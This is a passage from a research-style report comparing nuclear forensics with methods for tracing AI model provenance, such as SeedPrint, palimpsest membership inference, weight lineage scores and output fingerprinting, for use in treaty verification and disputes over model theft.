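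Training in stages can give one model two dates, as OLMo2's implied year shows. But one reason to doubt this reading of Claude Sonnet 4 is that the model refused 28.7 percent of the questions in the first period and 46.8 percent in the second. If refusals scored zero, the questions it did answer averaged about 1.75 points in both periods, so it answered less often but about as accurately. It may have had less information and correctly declined to guess, or Anthropic may have trained it to be cautious about recent events. Refusals by gpt-oss-120b also rose, from 5.9 to 32.2 percent, but its average on the questions it answered fell from about 0.77 to 0.28, which looks like a real loss of knowledge.

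The other reason comes from the other models, which serve as a background population. At least ten of them, from eight developers including Google, Meta, Amazon and Moonshot, first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023 as Claude Sonnet 4. Nine companies, counting Anthropic, are unlikely to have all ended a stage of pretraining then. The questions may become harder at that point, or the web collections they all use may become thinner. Grok-4 and GPT-4o have no such drop, so the questions cannot be much harder for every model. Whatever the cause, a drop that appears at the same date in models from nine developers is weak evidence about Anthropic's training stages.

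A model can also show two dates if its developer continued training somebody else's model, one from the parent's data and one from the new data. The makers of the Polish model in the test disclosed that they started from a Mistral model. If a model's origin were disputed, an early date that matched the suspected parent's cutoff would be a reason to compare the weights. It might also hint at which of two related models came first, though many unrelated models have similar cutoffs.

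When two plutonium clocks disagree, an analyst can calculate how much residue would explain the difference, because residue is known to make plutonium look older. No such theory exists for dating models. Researchers could begin to build one by running the news questions on the public checkpoints of a model whose training stages are known, such as OLMo2, to see whether a second stage of pretraining produces a second drop and how large it is.

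### What inspectors could establish

Suppose a limit on training took effect on 1 January 2027 and inspectors later found an undeclared model. If the model could answer many questions about March 2027, its developer must have done at least some training after the limit took effect. But a short round of fine-tuning on recent news would be enough to produce those answers, and a treaty like MIRI's draft would allow a small amount of further training.

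The tense test might help here because fine-tuning changes the implied year less than the stated year. An implied year of 2024 together with knowledge of March 2027 would suggest an older model with later fine-tuning, much as the plutonium isotopes and the americium date two different events in one sample. An implied year of 2027 would suggest that pretraining came after the limit. This is only a possibility for now, because the researchers tested the method mainly on small open models, its typical error is nearly a year, and shifting the dates in the fine-tuning data did move the implied year forward.

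Inspectors could not use either test to clear a developer. When several plutonium clocks agree on a date before a treaty, the state has good evidence that it purified the material before then. But a model with no trace of anything after 2024 could come from a training run in 2024 or from one in 2027 on old text, and the text alone would not show which.

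## Random seed and data order: traces of a single training run

The events in a model's training text date it only roughly, and many developers train on the same web collections. But every run also depends on two random choices unrelated to the developer's methods. The training program fills the weights with random numbers before training starts, and it shuffles the passages the model trains on. Both choices usually come from a random seed, a number the developer gives to the program's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers.

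Two models trained with the same code, data and settings but different seeds end up with different weights. An investigator who could recognise the starting weights or the order of the training text would have a source signature for a single training run, which is more specific than most nuclear signatures. The starting weights are less distinctive than the data order because programmers often choose the same few seeds, such as 42. Two developers who ran the same public code with the same seed and architecture could start from identical weights without any contact.

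### Why an untrained model favours some tokens

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of the starting weights. It argues that researchers had mostly tested earlier fingerprints on fine-tuned models, where detection is easier. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains why the starting weights leave a trace.

An untrained model can favour certain tokens, and the random seed can change which ones. Li's team gave 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000. With seed 42, one token was the top prediction for 6.35 percent of the longest sequences, compared with the 0.002 percent an even spread would give. With seed 43, a different token was the top prediction for 10.2 percent. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style model, where no token exceeded 0.09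 percent.

The cause is the activation function in the feed-forward part of each layer. ReLU, a common choice, replaces every negative number with zero. Lists without negative numbers tend to point in a similar direction, which is also why the layer-normalisation scales of unrelated models had such high cosines in the Solar dispute. If the inputs are random numbers with an average of 0 and a spread of 1, ReLU's outputs have an average of 0.40 and an average square of 0.5. The expected cosine between two unrelated outputs is therefore 0.40² / 0.5, or about 0.32 (exactly 1/π).

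Attention strengthens this effect by averaging over the tokens of a sequence, which partly cancels the differences between tokens but keeps their shared direction. In a simplified model with sequences of T tokens, the cosine between two sequences rises to T / (T + π − 1), which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. For any input, the output leans towards one direction set by the random weights, and the model favours the tokens closest to that direction.

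### The SeedPrint test

Training changes the token predictions a lot, so the test uses the output of the last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the model computes its predictions. The test compares two models in five steps.

1. Give both models the same random inputs.
2. For each model, average every position in the hidden layer over all the inputs, and list the positions with the highest averages.
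3. Keep the positions that are on both lists. These are the identity dimensions.
4. For each identity dimension, compute the Kendall correlation between the two models' values. It is the share of input pairs on which the models agree about which input gives the higher value, minus the share on which they disagree. If they agree on two pairs out of three, it is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33.
5. Put two tables of random numbers through the same steps, and test whether the models' correlations are higher. The result is a p-value, the probability of correlations this high if the models were unrelated. Li and colleagues count a p-value below 0.01 as evidence of shared lineage.

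An overlap between the lists is weak evidence by itself, because if each list has 50 of 768 positions, two unrelated models share about three by chance. Most of the evidence comes from the correlations in the fourth step.

| Models compared | Training between them | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of starting weights, different seeds (4 pairs) | none | 0.34 to 0.57 |
| Starting weights and trained model, same seed (4 pairs) | about 10 billion tokens | 10⁻⁹ to 0.003 |
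| Starting weights and trained model, different seeds (4 pairs) | about 10 billion tokens | 0.10 to 0.49 |
| Llama-2-7B and a finance model | 5 million tokens | 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Llama-2-7B and WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion tokens | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Llama-2-7B and Meditron-7B | 48 billion tokens | 0.0005 |
| Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion tokens | 0.002 |

The test gave the right answer every time, including for the four pairs in the third row, where all the trained models had seen the same text in the same order. But the experiments with known seeds used small 12-layer models, and after 10 billion tokens one of the four p-values was already 0.003. Solar Open 100B was trained on almost 2,000 times as many tokens. The Llama comparisons involve more training but start from Meta's finished model, so they test descent from that model, not from its seed. All of those Llama models are descendants, so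 they can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate at that size.

Li's team also compared SeedPrint with earlier methods, including the one HonestAGI used against Huawei. They trained two small models from different seeds on the same web text, then continued training one of them on children's stories. HonestAGI's method gave the two a correlation of 0.950, although they shared no weights. Its score for Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen was 0.927. The small models have only 12 layers, so a high correlation is more likely to arise by chance than it is for Pangu, but the result supports the suspicion that a shared training recipe can make one model look descended from another when it isn't.

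HuRef failed to identify a true descendant that had continued training on computer code. The descendant still scored higher than an unrelated model trained on the same code, 0.123 against 0.026 on one of HuRef's two measures. A threshold based on a background population of models might have identified it.

Unlike HuRef, SeedPrint matches hidden positions by their number, so someone who reordered a model's internal coordinates would break the match.

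### How much of the starting weights is left

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, give a reason for caution about larger runs. They trained image classifiers from starting weights of different overall sizes and measured the effect on final accuracy. With the simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, at a low learning rate, accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points. With Adam and its relatives, which most language-model developers use, it varied by 4 to 5 points. The experiment varied the size of the starting weights, not the seed, so a seed's pattern might survive even where the effect on accuracy does not.

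They also propose that weight decay erases the starting weights, just as it shrinks the embedding of an unused token. With the settings from that earlier example, about 2 percent of each starting weight is left at the end of training.

Two percent could be enough for an investigator with the seed and the training code, who could regenerate the starting weights and compare them with the finished model entry by entry. If the later changes are unrelated to the starting weights, the cosine similarity would be about 0.02, a hundred times the 0.0002 typical of unrelated matrices with 25 million entries. Doubling the weight decay would reduce it to about 0.0003, too close to chance to be useful for a single matrix.

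### Recognising a run from its outputs

An investigator who has only a model's text can try to identify the model with a classifier. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. Three of them differed only in the seed and scored nearly the same on HellaSwag (51.4, 52.0 and 52.2). Each of the three continued up to a million web pages from their first 50 characters. A smaller language model then learned to guess which of the three had written a text, a task where random guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

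| What differed between the three models | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters) | 55.6 percent |
| Learning rate | 49.4 percent |
| Seed (starting weights and data order) | 46.1 percent |
| Weight decay | 43.0 percent |
| Starting weights only | 39.9 percent |

Data order seems to matter more than starting weights. A simpler, word-counting classifier did about as well when only the order changed as when both changed. For comparison, the larger classifier reached 85 percent on public 7-billion-parameter models from six developers, where chance was 16.7 percent. A developer's model is therefore probably recognisable mostly because of its data and training recipe.

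A classifier with 40 percent accuracy is unreliable on one text but can identify the right model from many. Suppose it names the right model for 40 percent of texts and each of the other two for 30 percent. Over 1,000 independent texts, the right model would lead each rival by about 100 votes on average, with a standard deviation of only about 26. The classifier would still need large samples of every candidate's text for training, and it would name one of the candidates even if none of them had written the texts.

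The differences also fade as training goes on. When Suzuki's team trained models on up to a trillion tokens, the classifier gradually became less accurate at telling them apart, whether they differed in data order or in starting weights. By late in training, the models had all been trained on the same text, and their outputs had converged. Current models train on ten or more times as much text, so models that differ only in seed may produce almost indistinguishable outputs.

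### The palimpsest test

Language models tend to memorise the latest training text best. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer who has kept the order of the text in a training run can use this tendency to test whether somebody else's model derives from that run. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment that was scraped clean and written over but still shows traces of the older text.

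The developer takes a random sample of passages from the run, gets the probability that the suspect model gives to each, and divides it by the probability from an unrelated reference model, since some passages are easier to predict than others. The statistic is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of passages and d is the difference between a passage's rank by position in training and its rank by probability. Suppose five passages, in training order, have probability ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, with 5 the highest. The squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

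The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the training run. The developer shuffled the text, so under that hypothesis all 120 orders of the five passages are equally likely. Eight of them give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 8/120, or 0.067. The calculation needs no background population and is valid whatever the text is about.

For large samples, the test uses t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)), which has a known distribution under the null hypothesis. Kuditipudi's team measured correlations mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. To reach a p-value of 0.001, a developer would need about 950 passages if ρ is 0.1, 95,000 if it is 0.01, and 9.5 million if it is 0.001.

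The team tested 41 fine-tuned models descended from Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. All but six had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. Three of the models that most clearly escaped detection were small ones that did so because fine-tuning had damaged them, making them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The paper's main text gives the sample for Pythia models as 100,000 tokens, but its appendix gives it as 100,000 passages of 64 tokens. Only the appendix figure fits the results, because with 100,000 tokens the smallest p-values would require correlations above 0.5.

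The test identifies single runs. A Pythia model trained on the same data with a different seed had p-values above 0.5. By contrast, a 2025 test by Nikolić and two colleagues, which compares models' outputs, would have failed on a similar pair, because it scored two independently trained Pythia models as more alike (0.798) than one of them and its fine-tuned descendant (0.771).

The palimpsest test also appears to have exposed a labelling mistake. According to its documentation, the public model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. The test gave a p-value of 0.91 for the order of that version and 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the original Pile, so the model was almost certainly trained on the original.

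### How long the order lasts, and which way it points

Traces of early training survive a good deal of later training. An OLMo model still matched the order of its first pass through the data after another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. A later version did so after 2.3 trillion tokens, but the test needed 256 million tokens of queries and gave weaker evidence, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

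A match also indicates which model descends from the other, because a descendant carries traces of its parent's shuffle but the parent carries none of the descendant's. A similarity score between two sets of weights cannot do this. If Alibaba kept the training order of Qwen-2.5 14B, it could run this test on Pangu Pro MoE. A match would be strong evidence for HonestAGI's claim. A failure to match would be harder to interpret, because Pangu's 13 trillion training tokens are more than five times the longest later training in these experiments.

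The developer's records need protection against tampering, because a dishonest developer could sort passages by the probabilities that a rival's model gives them, claim that this was its own training order, and produce a perfect correlation. Outsiders would need proof that the order existed before the rival's model did, such as a cryptographic commitment like the one Choi and colleagues propose for random seeds. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers limit disclosure by revealing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

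The test can work through a commercial service that returns only text. With 3 million short prompts and one answer to each, it gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. Scoring 64 million tokens through one of OpenAI's cheaper models would have cost about $180 in May 2025.

### Testing text without access to the model

Kuditipudi et al. tried two methods for cases where the developer only has published text to work with, such as a suspected bot's posts.

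One method counts how many short word sequences in a model's text also appear in each batch of training data, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. It needs a lot of text. For a Pythia model that had trained exactly to the end of the indexed data, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million. After the model had trained for 43 percent more steps, even 19.2 million tokens gave a median of 0.29.

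The other method repeats the end of the training run with the same data in new random orders, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. For a tiny model trained on children's stories, 320 tokens of text gave a p-value below 0.001. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave p-values above 0.06. The results were erratic because only two copies were available.

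A few hundred tokens is about the length of a long social media post, so this method might detect a bot. But each copy for OLMo 2 required retraining on 50 billion tokens, about 1 percent of pretraining. In the experiments with tiny models, the test lost its power once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on 1 percent as much text as the original run used.

### What an investigator needs

| Test | What the investigator needs | Largest model tested |
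|---|---|---|
| SeedPrint | The suspect model's weights, and those of its possible parent or its starting point | 7 billion parameters |
| Output classifier | Many texts from every candidate model | 1 billion for differences in seed |
| Palimpsest, by querying the model | The training order and answers from the suspect model, preferably also a reference model | 12 billion |
| Palimpsest, from text alone | The training order, plus an index of the data or retrained copies | 7 billion |

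*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that most tests of a model's provenance start from a known base model. For an undeclared run, inspectors may have no base model, seed or data order, but they can still compare two models with each other. If they found similar models on computers in two countries, SeedPrint might show that both came from one run, as the isotopes did for the uranium from Ruse and Paris. It would not show who had trained them.

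The palimpsest test would be more useful if a treaty required developers to deposit the data order of every large run in advance. If a developer claimed that a suspicious model came from one of its declared runs, inspectors could test the model against that run's order. A model that matched no deposited order would probably come from an undeclared run, or from a declared one whose trace had faded. A match would not clear the developer, because it could have continued training the model in secret after the declared run ended.

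### Chance in nuclear material

Nuclear forensics has no counterpart to these traces. Chance determines which atoms split in a reactor, but a gram of uranium contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ atoms, so the random differences average out to roughly two parts in 100 billion. Livermore measured the uranium-235 in the Ruse powder to about four parts in 10,000, a precision at which two batches made from the same feed under the same conditions would look identical.

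Laboratories can distinguish batches made under different conditions, as they distinguished the Ruse and Paris powders by their purification dates. These differences come from a batch's history, so another batch could share them. Nobody has a record of the order in which individual atoms split, but a training program chooses its shuffle once, at random, and can record it, so a developer can look for the shuffle's effect even when that effect is tiny.

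Some random features of nuclear material, such as the arrangement of grains in one fuel pellet, are probably unique. Dissolving the pellet destroys that arrangement and leaves no trace of it in the recovered uranium. A fine-tuned model, however, still carries traces of the order in which its parent's training data was shuffled.

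## Copying, editing and forging weights, compared with blending and repurifying uranium

Dissolving a fuel pellet does not change its isotopes, so anyone who wants to disguise uranium has to do something more, such as blending it with other uranium, purifying it again, or adding something that makes it look older. These methods need equipment and material, and a careful laboratory can often detect them. A developer needs only a computer to disguise a model, and can start with a perfect copy of somebody else's.

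### Blending

A plant can mix 1 kg of uranium at 90 percent with 22.6 kg of natural uranium to get 23.6 kg at 4.5 percent, a normal level for reactor fuel. This is far easier than enrichment, because the plant only has to mix the uranium evenly. Blending also hides some of the enrichment work. The kilogram at 90 percent took about 193 SWU, but an analyst who assumed the plant had enriched all the fuel directly to 4.5 percent would calculate about 147.

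The isotope proportions of a blend are a weighted average of those in its ingredients, which limits what a forger can imitate. To reproduce the Ruse powder, which is 12.1 percent uranium-236, they would need an ingredient with at least that proportion, and only uranium that has spent a long time in a reactor contains that much. Recycled uranium that has been enriched again contains up to 0.3 percent, according to Fedchenko's book.

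Irradiated uranium is also hard to hide by dilution. If someone mixed one gram of the Ruse powder into a kilogram of natural uranium, about one atom in 8,000 would be uranium-236. Natural uranium contains so little of this isotope that only the most sensitive mass spectrometers can detect it. If the forger only stirs the two powders together, each particle keeps its own isotopes, and a laboratory that measures particles one at a time will find both ingredients. Mixing the uranium in solution or as a gas avoids this problem but requires a chemical plant.

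Enrichment removes some evidence of uranium's origin that blending would only dilute. The proportion of uranium-234 varies slightly from one ore deposit to another, and Fedchenko's book reports that this variation survives every step from the mine to uranium hexafluoride, but enrichment then erases it.

### Purifying again, and faking an age

Purifying uranium a second time makes it look younger than it is. A state might instead want new uranium to look old, because a treaty that banned only new production would allow material that inspectors believed was made before the ban.

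To fake the age of uranium, someone would have to add decay products. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230, which decays into radium-226. Uranium-235 decays through a short-lived intermediate into protactinium-231, which decays into actinium-227. Each of these four products gives a separate age. Radium-226 and actinium-227 are called granddaughters because they form from thorium-230 and protactinium-231 rather than directly from uranium.

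Suppose a plant purifies uranium completely and then adds as much thorium-230 as would build up in 40 years. A laboratory examines the uranium one year later. Thorium builds up in proportion to time t, and radium in proportion to the thorium already present, so in untouched uranium the amount of radium grows as t²/2. With A years' worth of added thorium and s years of waiting, the radium grows as As + s²/2. The age that an analyst would calculate from the radium is therefore

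t = √(2As + s²) = √(2 × 40 × 1 + 1²) = 9 years.

| Decay product measured | Apparent age |
|---|---|
| Thorium-230 | 41 years |
| Radium-226 | 9 years |
| Protactinium-231 | 1 year |
| Actinium-227 | 1 year |

The forger would have to add all four in matching amounts, and the two granddaughters, radium and actinium, are far more radioactive than the uranium. *Developing 226Ra and 227Ac age-dating techniques for nuclear forensics to gain insight*, from Livermore, describes how to measure the granddaughters and applies all four clocks to a uranium reference standard and to two pieces of highly enriched metal from an international exercise.

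Disagreement between clocks does not prove forgery, because thorium that a plant failed to remove has the same effect as thorium that somebody added. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that thorium ages for a series of American reference standards come out slightly too old, probably because purification was incomplete. Treinen, Gaffney and colleagues (2018), in *Improved protactinium spike calibration method applied to 231Pa-235U age-dating*, dated two standards by thorium and by protactinium. The two ages agreed for one standard but disagreed for the other in every repeat measurement. Melting and casting can also separate uranium metal from some of its decay products.

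The size of the disagreement is more informative. If a plant left as much thorium in the uranium as one year of decay produces, and the uranium is now 50 years old, the thorium and radium clocks would both give about 51 years and the protactinium clock 50. A gap of decades, as in the example above, is hard to explain by careless chemistry in otherwise pure uranium.

### Exact copies

Nuclear material picks up traces of the places it passes through. In early 2003 the IAEA found particles of uranium enriched to 2.6 percent at an Iraqi machining factory where nobody had ever handled nuclear material. The only known uranium of that enrichment in Iraq was an Italian shipment under IAEA seal, so the particles suggested that Iraq had secretly diverted some of it. The United States was threatening war at the time. Photographs of the sampling showed the inspector wearing the same sweater he had worn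 the day before, when he visited the sealed store. Fedchenko and Robert Kelley, who say one of them was directly involved, report that the sweater was covered with the particles.

Such dust can also reveal a previous owner. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles at Iranian sites in 2003, Iran said that they had come in on imported centrifuge parts and named Pakistan as the supplier. Pakistan handed over comparable parts in 2005, and the IAEA concluded from its analysis that most of the contamination was probably Pakistani.

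Copying a model leaves no trace in its weights, which are identical whether the file has passed through one computer or fifty. File names and dates can record a little of its route, but anyone can change them. Stealing a kilogram of uranium leaves a gap in an inventory, but stealing a copy of a model does not, because the owner still has the original. Possessing a model is therefore very weak evidence that someone trained it.

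Exact copying also helps investigators. Nuclear laboratories use up material when they measure it, and the IAEA takes six swipes at a time so that it can analyse two and keep four in reserve. But any number of laboratories can test identical copies of a model as often as they like, so if their results differ, the difference comes from their methods.

They can use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a whole file, to confirm that it is identical. Two different files practically never have the same hash. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so a hash cannot show that one model descends from another. Most users change weights for ordinary reasons, such as rounding the numbers so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models as often the result of many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across several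 countries.

### A signature with the common part removed

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, August 2026) describes a test of descent that uses only the weights. It applies to residual networks, which include most language models. Each block of such a network takes the list of numbers that represents a token, computes a correction, and adds it to the list.

The feed-forward part of a block computes its correction with two large matrices and a non-linear step between them. Multiplying the two matrices without the non-linear step gives the branch product, a square matrix whose entries measure how strongly each number in the list affects each number in the correction.

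In a trained network, the diagonal of the branch product, which measures the effect of each number on itself, stands out so strongly that a program can match the right pairs of matrices after those from all the model's blocks have been mixed up. The program matched the pairs correctly for every block in six families of language models, but for at most 4 percent of blocks in untrained networks. It did no better than chance on a network trained without the step that adds the correction to the list. The diagonal pattern is therefore a process signature, and finding it in two models is not evidence that they share an ancestor.

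Thakur and Khoury remove it by splitting each branch product M into two parts,

M = (average of the diagonal) × I + E,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder E is specific to one model. Take two unrelated models with these tiny branch products:

- A has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1)
- B has the rows (−2, 0) and (1, −2)

The cosine similarity of A and B is 8/√99, or 0.80, because both have large negative numbers on the diagonal. The diagonal averages −2 in each. Subtracting this average from the diagonal entries leaves (−1, 1) and (0, 1) for A, and (0, 0) and (1, 0) for B. The cosine similarity of these remainders is zero. Sionic AI made the same kind of correction in the Solar dispute when it subtracted the averages from the layer-normalisation scales.

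The lineage score then takes four steps.

1. Compute the remainder for every block of both models, and rescale each remainder to the same overall length.
2. Compare every block of one model with every block of the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. Average the similarities of the paired blocks. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.
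4. Score the first model against several independently trained models with the same layout. If the suspect scores higher than all of them, count it as related.

### Results on small and large models

For the main test, Thakur and Khoury trained eight small GPT-2-type models, with about 30 million weights each, on children's stories. They modified each model in seven ways. The final test used three of the eight, which gave 21 pairs of a model and its descendant and 24 unrelated pairs.

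| Relationship | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Small fine-tuning update merged in | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Further training on the same stories | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 30 to 70 percent of weights set to zero | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled from the model, no shared weights | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

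No unrelated pair scored above 0.004, so the test separated the two groups perfectly, partly because the task was easy. Ordinary cosine similarity between the weights also separated them perfectly, as did the branch products before the common part was removed. Removing that part lowered the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015, which would matter mainly when the inherited resemblance is faint.

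They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. Two close descendants, Meta's chat version and Vicuna, scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta trained on another 500 billion tokens, scored 0.336. Seven models that other groups trained independently with the same architecture scored close to zero. All seven are within 0.00005 of zero according to the paper's text, but its table lists 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7B.

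Chance alone would produce scores of about 0.00004. Each remainder has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so the similarity between two random ones is typically within 1/4,096 of zero, and averaging over 32 blocks reduces that range by a factor of √32. If the 0.0004 in the table is not a misprint, OpenLLaMA resembles LLaMA-2 slightly more than chance would explain, but CodeLlama's score is more than 800 times as high as OpenLLaMA's.

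Seven unrelated models are too few to support a strong statistical claim. If the suspect scores higher than all seven, the formal p-value is 1/8, or 0.125, however wide the gap is. The argument that a high score is unlikely to arise by chance is much stronger for models of this size, but it assumes that the remainders of unrelated models look random. That assumption failed in Thakur and Khoury's smallest networks, where unrelated pairs scored up to 0.20.

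If every further 500 billion tokens of training reduced the score by the same factor as in CodeLlama, nothing measurable would be left after the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reported for Pangu Pro MoE. But one measurement cannot show whether the decline continues at that rate. The score would not apply directly to Pangu anyway, because it requires two models with the same number of layers, the same width and the same kind of feed-forward block.

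### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

Some changes to a model's weights have no effect on its outputs. For example, someone can reorder the hidden units inside a block or move a scaling factor from one matrix to the next. These edits take almost no compute. Nuclear material has no equivalent, because any process that changes uranium's isotopic composition also changes its nuclear properties.

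The branch product is the same before and after both edits, so the lineage score does not change. Simpler measures fail after the edits. Thakur and Khoury tested several on 52 pairs of small networks and report the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, where 0.5 is chance. Before the edits, all the weight measures in the table below separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly or almost perfectly.

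| Measure | Hidden units reordered | Reordered and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage score | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Re-Basin, which realigns the units first | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Distance after matching blocks | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Singular values | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A value of 0.0 means that every disguised copy looked less like its original than an unrelated model did. In fine-tuned versions of four public models with 7 or 8 billion weights, reordering removed more than 93 percent of the cosine similarity but left the lineage score unchanged.

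Re-Basin did equally well, but the lineage score is faster, taking 5 milliseconds per pair of GPT-2 models against Re-Basin's 388. The difference hardly matters in a dispute about one pair, but it would matter to someone screening a public repository. Comparing all the pairs among 10,000 models of that size, about 50 million, would take three days with the lineage score and more than seven months with Re-Basin. The comparison left out HuRef and GhostSpec, which also rely on matrix products that survive such edits.

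The lineage score has a weakness that HuRef was designed to avoid. Thakur and Khoury point out that rotating the list of numbers passed between blocks would destroy the signature, but that in current models the rotation would also damage the model because of the layer-normalisation scales. Renumbering the positions in the list is a special case that avoids this damage, because someone can renumber the scales too. It would scramble the remainders without changing the model's behaviour, so a complete copy would score near zero. An investigator could probably undo the renumbering by matching positions in the two models' vocabulary tables before computing the score.

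A thief can also deliberately make small changes to the model. Thakur and Khoury optimised a small network to lower its lineage score while keeping its outputs close to the original's. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model increased the network's error by 1.5 percent, and getting it reliably below that level increased the error by 12 percent. Nobody knows how much the error would increase for a large language model. Unrelated large models score much closer to zero than unrelated small ones, so a thief would have to remove more of the resemblance.

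### Distillation

No test that compares weights can detect distillation, because no weights pass from teacher to student. As expected, the students in the GPT-2 experiment scored 0.002, the same as independently trained models. The experiment provides little evidence about strong imitation, because the students matched their teachers' next token only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did, at 79 percent.

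An investigator who suspects distillation has to look at behaviour. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives each model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and records the 20 most likely next tokens. For each prompt, it divides the number of tokens that appear on both models' lists by the number that appear on either. If two lists share 13 of 20 tokens, they contain 27 different tokens and the overlap is 13/27, or 0.48.

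Answers from models with the same tokenizer share some common tokens whatever the prompt. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues also compare answers to mismatched prompts and subtract that overlap. The averages across 32 models were as follows.

| Relationship between two models | Overlap | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.39 | 0.33 |
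| Same family, different size | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Judged by their outputs, two models trained on the same text but sharing no weights look at least as closely related as a model and its fine-tuned descendant. The effect does not require a shared developer. Cerebras's models and the Pythia models were both trained on the Pile, and their outputs were much more similar than those of unrelated models (0.35 against 0.15 after the correction), despite their different tokenizers. Output similarity is therefore more like an impurity pattern from shared ore than like inherited isotopes.

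DeepSeek's R1 distillations are a good test because they have two kinds of ancestor. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing models from Alibaba and Meta on text from its own R1 model, so each distillation has a parent that supplied its starting weights and a teacher that supplied its training text. Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidates for each of five such models. The true parent came first once and second four times, behind a close relative such as a version of the parent fine-tuned to follow instructions. When they removed the true parent from the list, the method still ranked a relative from the same developer first, so a high rank narrows the search but doesn't prove that a candidate is the parent.

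The teacher was much harder to detect. Wu and colleagues queried DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek developed into R1, and measured how often 13 other models gave the same first token. The distilled models did not stand out as a group. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 86 percent of the time, slightly more than any of the distilled models. The best evidence comes from a single pair with the same starting weights: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 69 percent of the time, and its distilled version agreed 79 percent of the time. An accuser could rarely make this comparison, because it requires the student's starting weights.

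### Merges and mixed origins

Merging, like blending, combines several sources in one product. When a developer averages two models, each merged weight m equals w × a + (1 − w) × b, where a and b are the parents' weights and w is the share of the first parent. An investigator who has both parents can solve for w from any single weight. If a is 0.30, b is 0.10 and m is 0.15, then w is 0.25. Every other weight should give the same w, so a large model provides billions of checks on that value. For a uranium blend, the four isotopes give an analyst just enough information to work out the shares of four known ingredients, with none left to check the result.

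Further training blurs this calculation, and an investigator who has only one of the parents must fall back on a similarity score. Such a score does not rise in proportion to the share. The branch product multiplies two merged matrices, so the first parent's contribution is w², the second's is (1 − w)², and the rest is a mixture of both. If the parents are unrelated and their matrices are of similar size, the merged model's similarity to the first parent is about

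w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

A parent with a three-quarter share would score about 0.9, and one with a quarter share about 0.1. Real merges usually combine models with a common ancestor, so both scores would be higher.

Thakur and Khoury tested 40 harder cases with small networks. Half were averages of two models, and half were grafts, which took some blocks from one model and the rest from another. The score rose consistently with the inherited share. But a score of about a third could mean either that a developer copied every block and then trained the model for a long time, as with CodeLlama, or that a third of the blocks are unchanged copies. The similarities of individual blocks, before averaging, should distinguish these cases.

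Cisco uses the term "provenance entanglement" for models whose technical ancestry crosses companies and countries in ways the label does not show. Its example is Nvidia's Nemotron family. Nvidia built some Nemotron models on Alibaba's Qwen, others on Meta's Llama, and others on its own weights. It has also used Qwen models to generate training text.

Cisco compared the weights of 184 models and counted how many of each Nemotron model's 15 nearest neighbours were Qwen models. VAIL, a company that worked with Cisco on the study, compared the behaviour of 1,159 models and counted the Qwen models among each Nemotron model's 100 nearest neighbours.

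| Starting weights of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9 percent | 28.1 percent |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9 percent | 20.4 percent |
| Llama | 0.0 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0 percent | 14.9 percent |

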